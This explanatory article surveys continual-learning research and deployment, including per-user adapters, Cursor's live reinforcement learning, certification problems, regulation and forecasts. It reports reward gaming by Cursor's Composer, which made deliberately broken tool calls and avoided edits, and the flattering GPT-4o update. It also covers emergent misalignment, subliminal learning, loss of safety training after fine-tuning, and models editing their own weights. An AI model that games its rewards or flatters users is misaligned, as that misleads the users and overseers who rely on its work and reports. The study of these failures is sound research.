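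A sparse memory layer contains a large number of slots, and each token uses only a few of them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) updates only the slots that matter most for the new text, and leaves alone those that the model uses for everything. On factual questions, this gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA. Most existing models have no such layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added them to an already trained model with half a billion parameters, which then learned new facts with little forgetting. Facts suit this approach because each concerns a small set of words. Learning to negotiate would probably involve far more slots.

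*Nested Learning* proposes updating different parts of a network at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to the current text, while the slow parts change rarely and retain useful information for longer. This replaces the usual sharp division between context and fixed weights. Hope, a network built this way, improved results on continual learning and long-context tasks. The idea fits the invoice case well because a rule that comes up every week could move gradually into the slower parts while a supplier's phone number is forgotten. But the network still has to learn which information to keep, and rare information can also be important.

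Another remedy is to rehearse old material along with the new. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, trained a model on six sets of facts in turn. Without rehearsal, the model kept 19.3 percent of what it had learned from the first set after five later updates. It kept 84.8 percent when the researchers replayed samples of the earlier material during each update.

However, the model then became worse at learning. In a similar sequence with an 8-billion-parameter model, recall of newly taught material fell from 76 percent for the first set to 38 percent for the last. A second run showed almost the same decline. In another comparison, a model that trained on 3,000 facts all at once recalled 61.2 percent of them, while one that learned them in sequence with rehearsal recalled 31.0 percent. Rehearsal also requires keeping the old material, which a company may not want to do with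 its customers' conversations.

Liu and colleagues also make updates reversible. Developers often release models with each weight rounded to one of 16 values. The method changes each weight only within the range that rounds to its released value, so rounding the updated weights restores the released file exactly, and an operator can remove the new knowledge by subtracting the update. Updates can still have side effects while in use. Over one full cycle of updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by 13.7 points.

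The same study illustrates the difference between facts and skills. After the researchers wrote unfamiliar Python libraries into a model's weights, it picked the right name for a function's setting 2.7 to 3.6 times as often as it would have by chance. But models with fewer than 27 billion parameters got no better at following the rules for using the libraries, and the researchers leave open whether writing libraries into the weights helps a model write programs that run.

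### Updating the weights while reading

Test-time training treats the session itself as training text. The model reads a batch of tokens, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts its weights before reading on:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

Here $W_i$ are the weights after batch $i$, $\ell_i$ is the average prediction error on that batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The text influences later predictions through the weights, even after the model can no longer attend to it.

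An ordinary model gains little from this, because its developer trained it to predict well with fixed weights, not to improve quickly when they change. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, therefore train the starting weights for the purpose. For each training text, they run through all $n$ updates and measure

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

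which is the average error when the model updates itself as it reads. They then adjust the starting weights $W_0$ to reduce it. In effect, pre-training teaches the model how to learn from a text, and each later text supplies the content. In a small demonstration, a network with no attention at all did almost as well as one with full attention after this training, while updating an ordinarily trained version helped only slightly.

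The full method limits attention to the most recent 8,000 tokens and updates the weights after every 1,000. Only some layers change, all in the last quarter of the network. Each block in that quarter also has an extra layer that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pre-training.

With 3 billion parameters and texts of 128,000 tokens, this model predicted the next token slightly better on average than a model with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast. It also needs no cache that grows with the text. But it was much worse at finding an exact detail. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens, the self-updating model retrieved it 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the full-attention model.

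The model apparently found the passkey only when it was still in the 8,000-token attention window, and the weight updates didn't help. Its success rate was 24 percent at 32,000 tokens, 13 percent at 64,000 and 6 percent at 128,000, almost exactly the share of the text that fits in the window. The updates must store something else, such as the topic, the style and recurring words. A model that read a company's correspondence this way might learn that the company is careful about payments but forget the figure of €10,000. However, a real rule would probably come up more than once, unlike the hidden passkey.

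Tandon and colleagues also start each new text from the same initial weights, so the experiment doesn't test memory from one session to the next. For now, test-time training is mainly a way to handle a long context with less computation. Its more general contribution may be to show how much better weight updates work when a developer has trained the model to benefit from them.

### Learning from what users say next

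Users often reveal what was wrong with an answer in their next message. In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model says yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains. The researchers add the complaint to the model's context and recompute the probability of each word in its original answer. The explanation becomes much less probable, so training discourages it. This is self-distillation with the user's reply as the context. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 times 4, the probabilities hardly change, and the model correctly learns almost nothing.

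The method quickly learned a simulated user's preferences. Qwen3-4B summarised online posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time, and after 200, more than 95 percent. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted. In another experiment, the larger Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and retained the earlier ones.

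This is the best evidence so far that a model can update its weights usefully from about as much experience as one person provides. But the model had to learn only about 3 bits of information (concise or detailed, casual or formal, beginner or expert), and it already knew how to write in each style. Simply describing the user's preferences in the prompt worked about as well. In the 50-interaction experiment, the same model also played the user and judged the results, so the reported preference may be more consistent than a real person's.

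Real conversations taught the models much less, though the two experiments aren't directly comparable because the tests here measure general quality rather than one user's taste. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and its score on a hard test of knowledge rose from 62.5 to 63.3 percent. With randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7 percent and the knowledge score stayed about the same. The model didn't forget much, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data had badly damaged Qwen3-4B. With the new method, Qwen3-4B improved more than the larger model on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and programming questions.

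Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually teach such a model to be evasive or unsafe, because the method doesn't distinguish a helpful correction from a manipulative one.

### Deciding what to learn from a reply

A user's complaint can also contain several parts that the model should treat differently. Suppose a manager replies that an invoice went out without Priya's approval, asks for a friendlier tone with this supplier, and adds a question about lunch. The model should always follow the approval rule, use the friendlier tone only where it fits, and learn nothing from the question.

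*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the model sort each piece of feedback into one of three categories: requirements, optional changes, and comments with nothing to learn from. One adapter learns the requirements through self-distillation, so they become default behaviour. A second adapter uses the draft answer to determine whether an optional change would improve it. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed only 19 percent of feedback as requirements, 43 percent as optional and 38 percent as nothing to learn from. A method that made every comment default behaviour would therefore often teach the model the wrong thing.

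On MemoryBench, which tests whether a system can use earlier feedback on new requests, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues raised it only to 49.6, and it slightly lowered the score of a 14-billion-parameter model. None of the systems that retrieve past conversations or keep notes beat the original model's average. Notes helped a lot in the bank experiment, but there the agent met the same customers' problems again rather than new requests.

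The second adapter has to learn when to leave a draft unchanged. When the researchers left out training examples in which the draft needed no change, the 14-billion-parameter system's score on IFEval fell from 69.7 to 57.6 percent, apparently because it kept revising answers that already met the instructions. Scores rose again after a second round of training on feedback about the updated model's own answers, but two rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would last.

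Most of this feedback came from a simulated user. Li and colleagues used another model to check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, actionable and informative about the error. Simulated feedback met all four criteria for 97.0 percent of tasks, compared with 50.4 percent for real users. This difference probably helps explain why training on real conversations improved the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on similar requests by only about 1 point, though it improved its IFEval score by nearly 4. It also suggests that matching the 50 simulated interactions in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiment would take more than 50 interactions with a real person.

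### Writing an adapter for each user

*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce the weight changes for each user, which avoids retraining for each one. This network reads a batch of a user's recent interactions, updates a fixed-size numerical summary of the user, and outputs the weight changes as an adapter in a single pass. It learns from many users' histories to produce adapters that make each user's actual responses more probable. The system skips an update when new interactions are no more surprising than usual.

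On three tasks that involve predicting users' choices, such as how they would tag a film, the model with adapters averaged 74.2 percent accuracy. The original model averaged 55.7 percent, the model with the user's entire history in its prompt 62.5 percent, and a model fine-tuned separately for each user 64.8 percent. Accuracy with the adapters was 70.2 percent for the users least like those in the training data. On writing tasks, the methods differed little.

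The summary takes up 8.7 megabytes per user, however long the history is. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model than the one in this experiment, would need that much memory to cache 27 tokens. With a history of 20,000 tokens, fine-tuning a new adapter took over 100 times as much compute as a WASP update.

The experiments that follow users over time show a smaller benefit from continual learning itself. When the model wrote product reviews in a user's style, a score for overlap with the user's real reviews rose from 0.279 without personalisation to 0.329 after the model had read only the first batch of the user's history. Updating with every later batch raised the score to 0.336. Almost nine tenths of the gain came from the first batch, although the advantage of updating generally grew as histories got longer. In a separate test with artificial film preferences, the model learned when a user changed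 their mind about a genre and still remembered their preferences for genres that the update didn't mention.

WASP learns so quickly because it has already learned from other people's histories how users tend to differ. That works well for tastes, such as a dislike of horror films, and for writing habits, because both vary in similar ways from person to person. It should work less well for arbitrary details, such as one company wanting Priya to approve its invoices above €10,000, because a network can't learn these from other users' histories, even thousands of them. Xie and colleagues didn't test such details.

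## What deployed systems learn from use, and what holds them back

Commercial products use simpler methods than these experiments do. Most store notes about their users. Some developers also retrain their models on pooled conversations every few months, and at least one company has updated a model's weights from live use several times a day.

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and since April 2025 ChatGPT has also been able to draw on a user's past conversations. Anthropic added a similar feature to Claude later in 2025. These features add text about the user to the model's context without changing its weights. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains an unreleased "dreaming" feature. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel guesses that this feature will also mostly write notes.

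Conversations can also affect the weights, but slowly and in bulk. A developer collects them from users who allow it, mixes them with other data and trains a later version of the model. If a user corrects a chatbot in March, a model released that summer may, at best, make that kind of mistake less often.

Companies can build and run their own agents on Microsoft's Foundry platform and have their experts rate and comment on records of the agents' work, according to Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*. They can also train some models on their own data with reinforcement learning. This can give a company its own model weights, though its staff still have to measure and test the changes.

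### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI tools, is the clearest public example of learning from live use. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept its suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

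Often no one could predict from the code what the user will do next, and the model should then suggest nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter for this. It scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15 percent. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning on users' reactions to train the Tab model itself when to suggest nothing.

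In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 25 percent. The model therefore earns the most by staying silent whenever acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor's real reward also allows for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

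To increase the average reward $J$, the training program adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\right]$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model did, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gave to doing that, and $R$ is the reward. An accepted suggestion becomes more probable and a rejected one less probable. The formula holds only for suggestions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. That allows 12 to 16 updates a day, each based on up to about 30 million requests.

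The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to reject. This helps in a tool that can interrupt people at every keystroke, but the improvement is modest for so much data, and the figures are Cursor's own.

### Training a coding agent on its users

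*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments, which reproduce a computer well but not the person giving the instructions. In live training, real people give the instructions.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version of its model, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The process takes about five hours. Each cycle needs a large batch of interactions because users' responses are a noisy measure of quality.

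In a live comparison, Composer 1.5's code stayed in users' projects 2.28 percent more often after this training, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

Simulated practice probably still matters more. Cursor attributed the improvements in Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). One of those methods closely resembles self-distillation. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a list of the available tools into its context and trains the model to match the resulting predictions without the list. So at least one company has used a form of self-distillation commercially, but to improve a model that all its users share.

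Live training also led Composer to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't count against it. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a broken call earns 0, the broken call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below half. The Tab model's reward of 0 for making no suggestion has a similar effect, but Cursor intended it.

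Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but users who want their software to work will complain. The researchers add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. That condition is hard to meet when users like an answer that is bad for them.

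### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its 2 May explanation, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

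The tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The update was an ordinary periodic one, not live training. A live system with the same reward could have made the problem worse with every cycle, because a more flattering version would have received more approval. Coding tools have some protection against this because programmers tend to delete code that doesn't work.

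### Why one user's job is different

Each Tab update uses about 30 million requests from a very large number of people. One programmer triggering 5,000 requests a day would take about 16 years to produce that many.

Pooling works for Tab because all users give the model evidence about the same thing, which is what edits people accept. One programmer may reject a good suggestion because the phone has just rung, but such accidents average out over millions of suggestions, as they don't in smaller samples. A developer who wants to tell a 25 percent success rate from a 26 percent one with reasonable confidence needs about 15,000 attempts at each. A clerk who processes 50 invoices a day would take 300 working days to provide 15,000 attempts.

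Pooling also fails when users need different things. If one company requires Priya's approval for invoices above €10,000 and another allows its staff to pay them immediately, their corrections push the shared weights in opposite directions. At best, a shared model can learn to look for the company's rule in its context.

Patel had not seen any product update its weights during use to learn different things for different users. Jackson and colleagues said Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, and Foundry's customers can now train models on their own data, but neither amounts to an agent that learns a job as a new employee would.

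The absence of such a product is weak evidence that nobody can build one. Companies publish little about their training, so one of them could be testing such a product internally. A company with a working method could also decide that selling it would be too expensive or too risky.

### Who may use the data

Patel estimates that an AI lab uses 30 to 50 percent of its computing power to serve users, and considers it a waste that the model learns nothing from this work. But much of the data the model processes belongs to customers, and AI companies generally promise business customers not to train shared models on their data without permission. A model that had learned one bank's fraud detection rules might reveal them to a competitor or a criminal.

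Customers who are willing to share data also need to know who will receive it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that in August 2026 Cursor turned on Origin, its code-hosting service, by default for paid plans without publishing data terms for it. While SpaceX was buying Cursor, Cursor employees investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation doesn't establish that any data did, but it illustrates that customers may trust a company with their code and later find that its new owner trains its own models.

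### A separate model for every customer

Giving each customer its own weights would keep customers' data separate, but full copies are expensive. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies would fill about 124 servers of the size Knoche describes. Many would sit idle most of the day.

Separate copies also make it less efficient to serve many people at once. The chips have to read the model's weights to produce a token, and one reading of a shared model can serve 100 users. If each user had a different model, the chips would have to do 100 readings.

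Adapters avoid most of this expense. An adapter 1 percent the size of Llama 3 70B takes up 1.4 gigabytes, and a server can apply many customers' adapters while reading the main weights only once. Sheng and colleagues demonstrated a system that serves thousands of adapters in *S-LoRA* (2023). The cost of serving is therefore a good explanation for why customers don't each have a full copy of the model, but a much weaker one for why they don't each have an adapter.

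Upkeep may be the greater problem. An adapter fits only the model it was trained for, so each new model makes all the old adapters obsolete. The company would have to retrain them, possibly on records it no longer has permission to keep, and then test each one.

### Tests that describe an earlier model

Liu and colleagues argue that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of certification, not the computing required. A released model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so they don't cover the updated model.

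Their reversible updates address part of this. Each weight stays within the range that rounds to its released value, so an auditor can check every weight and recover the exact file the developer tested by rounding.

However, the customer uses the updated weights, not the rounded ones, and Liu and colleagues say they don't claim that the original validation applies to the updated weights. Within these limits, they taught models 83 to 99 percent of a collection of facts, and they see no reason why the same method couldn't change a model's behaviour.

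In one failed run, the researchers moved every weight back into its permitted range after training had gone badly wrong. The model would then have passed the check on its file, but its perplexity was still about 2.1 million, compared with roughly 10 to 30 for the working models in the study.

Successive updates also use up the permitted range. In the smaller models, the estimated capacity for all updates together was only about two to three times what the first update wrote. Once it is full, the operator has to round the updated weights again and release a new file, which needs new tests.

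The fixed original is still useful for detecting slow decline. Suppose each update lowers a test score by 0.1 points, and the test has a margin of error of 1 point. Comparing each version with the one before wouldn't reveal the decline, but after 50 updates the model would be 5 points worse. Dotson reports that in Foundry each improvement becomes the next baseline, so teams there should also keep comparing new versions with the original.

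Automated tests can keep up with frequent updates, as Cursor's five-hour cycle demonstrates, but human reviewers can't check the more than 1,700 versions a year that this pace allows. The flattering version of GPT-4o had done well in its automated tests, so such tests can miss problems.

A company also cannot safely reserve human review for large changes to the weights. In an experiment by Takehi, Khattab and colleagues at MIT, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 percent of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes this result and a later study in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights without any training. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The later study's researchers, led by a team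 at the University of Illinois, want a person to approve every model an AI system produces this way. Nobody had independently replicated their result by late November, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

### Safety training after an update

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training on harmless material can partly undo this. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests answered in a seriously harmful way rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat. Forgetting is a likely reason, since training only on helpful answers does not reinforce refusal.

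In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The training data was harmful, but a filter for offensive text would have let it through.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, then removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The remaining data looked harmless, but when they trained a copy of the original model, from before it became misaligned, on that data, it gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time. The effect generally disappeared when the model that wrote the numbers and the one trained on them were built on different models.

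In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, so if someone manipulated the teacher through its context, the student might pick up more than a check of the text would reveal. These experiments didn't test that, and self-distillation tends to change a model less than ordinary fine-tuning does. A company that updated its model this way would still have to repeat its safety tests, even if the sessions contained only invoices.

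### How the rules treat a modified model

Regulators mostly handle systems that keep learning by asking developers to describe the changes in advance. Once the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, these systems will need a new assessment after a substantial modification. A system that keeps learning won't need one for changes that its provider specified beforehand and included in the first assessment. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device manufacturer's plan that sets out future changes and how the manufacturer will test them.

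This works for narrow changes, such as adjusting a diagnostic program to a new type of scanner. It is harder to apply to an agent that learns on the job, because its provider can't list in advance everything customers will teach it.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a compute threshold instead. A company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Indian Express, a Cursor executive said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute. By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model, far above the threshold.

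Training an adapter on one company's correspondence would fall far below the compute threshold. Yet 6,000 examples were enough to make GPT-4o misaligned, so the amount of computing an update uses is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

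## Forecasts of whether and when learning will move into deployment

Commercial systems have so far learned little from any one customer. Forecasters disagree about whether that will change soon, whether it needs to, and who or what will work out how to change it. They rarely give both a date and a probability for their forecasts, so their assumptions are easier to test than the timing they predict.

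### Learning within a session might be enough

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says he thinks the AI labs are betting that, with enough training on checkable tasks and a long enough context, a model could learn any job within a session. If they are right, neither inefficient training nor fixed weights will matter much.

Patel suggests some demanding tests for such a model. One is whether it could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice about winning his Texas Senate seat in 1948 than Johnson could give himself. Another is whether it could have built SpaceX with $100 million in 2002. He doesn't know whether raising spending on training environments from billions of dollars to a trillion would produce a system like that.

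*Prosaic Continual Learning* defends a more modest version, in which context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The evidence is mixed. Frontier models now learn unfamiliar games from very few actions, but in the simulated bank, Claude Sonnet 5 still failed most of the tasks for which its notes already contained a correction.

Byrnes's deeper objection, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, is that a learner that uses evidence to choose between hypotheses can't choose one it can't represent. A doctor who knows ten diseases can use symptoms to tell them apart, but a longer list of symptoms won't lead that doctor to an eleventh. Byrnes thinks the ideas a language model would need for truly new work lie far outside the range it learned from people, however long its context is. If someone built a language model that kept learning, he says,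 the learning would come from the program that collects data and retrains the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly suggests that updating a model's weights could form new abstractions, which context alone may not do.

This objection is hard to test because nobody knows how wide a model's range is. Reinforcement learning also goes beyond imitation. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were new to the models, but they had objects, obstacles and goals like those in many other games. A harder test would use a field that has gained entirely new concepts since the model was trained.

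According to *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive when AI systems got continuous learning. AGI is roughly an AI system as broadly capable as a person. This account is second-hand, the remark is more than a year old, and Altman may not have meant learning that changes a model's weights.

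### Patel's picture of the end of 2027

Patel expects reinforcement learning to produce agents competent enough for real work, including some work unlike their training tasks. He imagines an agent working alongside a user for a week, after which the user gives it a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the rating is positive, the developer distils what the agent learned into the base model, perhaps through self-distillation or simulated practice. This makes the model better at tasks similar to those it could already do, so the following week it can take on work slightly less like its original training tasks. He thinks that by the end of 2027 this could be the main way AI systems improve.

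The least certain premise is that anyone can distil a week of work into a model's weights without damaging the model. In the experiments so far, small models learned simple preferences from a few dozen interactions, but when they were taught 20 facts one at a time, they lost more than half of them. Larger models are better at self-distillation, so these results may understate how well a frontier model would do.

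The thumbs up is also a weak safeguard. It provides at most one bit of information a week, and in Patel's scheme it decides only whether the model learns from the session. What the model learns comes from the session itself, so if a user approves a week's work without noticing a mistake in it, the model may learn the mistake too. The flattering version of GPT-4o showed that training on user approval can go badly wrong.

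Some products may well update their weights for individual organisations by the end of 2027, since companies can already train certain models on their own data. But learning from use would be the *main* source of improvement only if it improved models more than a year of new pre-training and reinforcement learning did. Cursor, which has trained on live use more openly than any other company, still credited its next model's gains mostly to other improvements in training. Patel's date therefore looks early for the claim that models will improve mainly by learning from use.

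He also bets in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote, largely because AI complements their work. His reason is that engineers face problems every day that are very different from anything in the training data. The two forecasts are in some tension, because a model that learned on the job would get better at those problems. Both could still come true if companies adopt such models slowly, or if cheaper software makes people want much more of it.

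### Automating AI research first

According to Patel, the laboratories have a different plan for work that they can't prepare a model for in advance. They intend to automate AI research and leave the problem of sample efficiency to the automated researchers. Forethought defends a version of this plan, which has four steps:

1. Developers use today's data-hungry methods to build AI systems that match human AI researchers. At that point, a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human staff.
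2. These systems improve AI software very quickly inside data centres, in what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.
3. They discover ways of learning that need as little real data as people do, or less.
4. Systems that learn in these ways pick up jobs across the economy.

The plan relies on systems that learn inefficiently to discover efficient learning. This isn't necessarily circular, since people who are slow at arithmetic invented calculators. AI research also suits a system that needs a lot of data better than most work does, because many experiments run entirely on computers and produce a numerical result, such as a validation loss. Forethought adds that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so a thousand experiments don't need a thousand times the data.

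The first step, automating research, may take longer than the laboratories hope. Forethought accepts that little data demonstrates good research taste, meaning a sense of which experiments are worth running, and that a shortage of suitable data could significantly delay this automation.

A shortage of compute could stop the second step. Some improvements to algorithms help only when a developer also trains with more compute and data. Forethought suggests that if training compute stayed constant, algorithms might improve only half as fast, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. It classifies this as a shortage of compute rather than data, which is consistent with its claim that data won't prevent an explosion, but the delay to sample-efficient models would be the same under either label.

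### The paradigm tax

Even if an explosion starts, Forethought expects a problem that it calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, that material wouldn't exist, and adding a few papers about it to the next model's training data wouldn't be enough for a model that needs so many examples. AI systems could therefore match people at research on existing methods but fall behind when they work with their own inventions.

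A small version of this problem already exists. Models given the specifications of an unfamiliar programming library in their prompt still often misused its functions.

Developers could address the first slowdown by having AI systems write a lot of varied material about each new method, or by improving learning within a session. Forethought expects a second slowdown once training data reaches the standard of the best human experts. Until then, developers can improve the data by paying better experts, but after that AI systems have to produce demonstrations better than any they were trained on. Forethought thinks the two slowdowns together are unlikely to make the explosion take more than twice as long.

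Its argument that progress would still accelerate is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 8 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the series runs 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and adds up to 16 months. A tax of 50 percent on every generation makes it 12, 6, 3, 1.5, which adds up to 24 months. Everything takes longer, but each generation still takes half as long as its predecessor. In general, if $f$ is the ratio between successive generations and $\tau$ is the tax, generation $n$ takes

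$$T_n = (1+\tau)\,T_0 f^{\,n}$$

where $T_0$ is the untaxed length of the first generation, counted as $n=0$. A constant $\tau$ cancels out when one generation is compared with the next.

The argument depends on the tax staying roughly constant. If $1+\tau$ doubled with each generation in this example, every generation would take as long as the last, and there would be no acceleration. The tax could rise like this if the first successor to the transformer resembled it closely but later ones had less and less in common with anything people have written about. But a laboratory that had solved the problem once might never face it again. Forethought describes the tax both as a similar handicap for every new paradigm and as one that ends once AI systems can master concepts missing from human text. There is no data to test either description, because no AI system has yet replaced the paradigm it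 learned from.

### Whether the new algorithm would work outside the data centre

The third step has several possible routes. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people's sample efficiency, and is more hopeful about learning within a session. It thinks a model would need to store "thoughts" (internal states instead of words) to build up new concepts as it works. A different model probably couldn't read these states, so a company would lose one of the main advantages of written notes. The other two routes are practice on generated data and a massive search for entirely new methods.

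Forethought expects an algorithm that learns well on computer tasks to learn ordinary jobs well too, because learning algorithms transfer to new domains better than trained networks do. One of its examples is the human brain, which evolved for life on the savanna but can do string theory. Evolution did not select for that ability, but a company could deliberately select for algorithms that transfer. It could develop one on mathematics and programming, test it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a few real jobs, and keep revising it until it worked on all of them.

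Human brains, however, evolved on the real savanna rather than in a simulation. Nobody there could repeat an attempt, feedback was rare, and other people's intentions mattered. The resulting ability then transferred to tidier problems such as mathematics. Forethought's argument depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from tidy problems to messy ones. Its proposed tests on real jobs would reveal a failure to transfer, but each test would take as long as the job takes to show results, which could be years for a new business.

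### Learning most jobs within a year

Forethought guesses that once the explosion has happened, AI systems would need at most a year to learn most of the work in competitive industries. It gives no calendar date for the explosion.

The guess assumes that companies can collect the necessary data quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience per occupation. For a job that only one person does, an AI system would have to shadow that person, as an apprentice would.

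Those 300 years of recordings would cover a wide range of situations, but no single recording would be longer than four months. Four months is long enough to learn how people prepare accounts but much too short to show whether a factory was built in the right place, so the system would have to learn that kind of judgement from older records or its own experience.

Companies might also refuse to share data that sets them apart from their competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could offer a firm more than the firm ever expects to earn from its data, perhaps in shares, or train a model that only that firm may use. It argues that once one firm in an industry had such a model, its rivals would struggle to keep refusing. The second option seems more realistic, but each model would then learn from only one firm's data, so the timetable would depend almost entirely on the new algorithm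 being as sample-efficient as Forethought hopes. Forethought acknowledges that employees, regulators and slow managers could add further delay.

### A brain-like algorithm on one graphics card

Byrnes expects sample-efficient AI to come from a learning algorithm like the human cortex's. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times, and that it starts out nearly blank. He says the algorithm has to be fairly simple because its description fits in the genome. He concludes that someone will eventually find it or something like it, and that language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers scale them.

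He thinks a system with human-level ability could learn from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. He says AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, but adds that nobody really knows.

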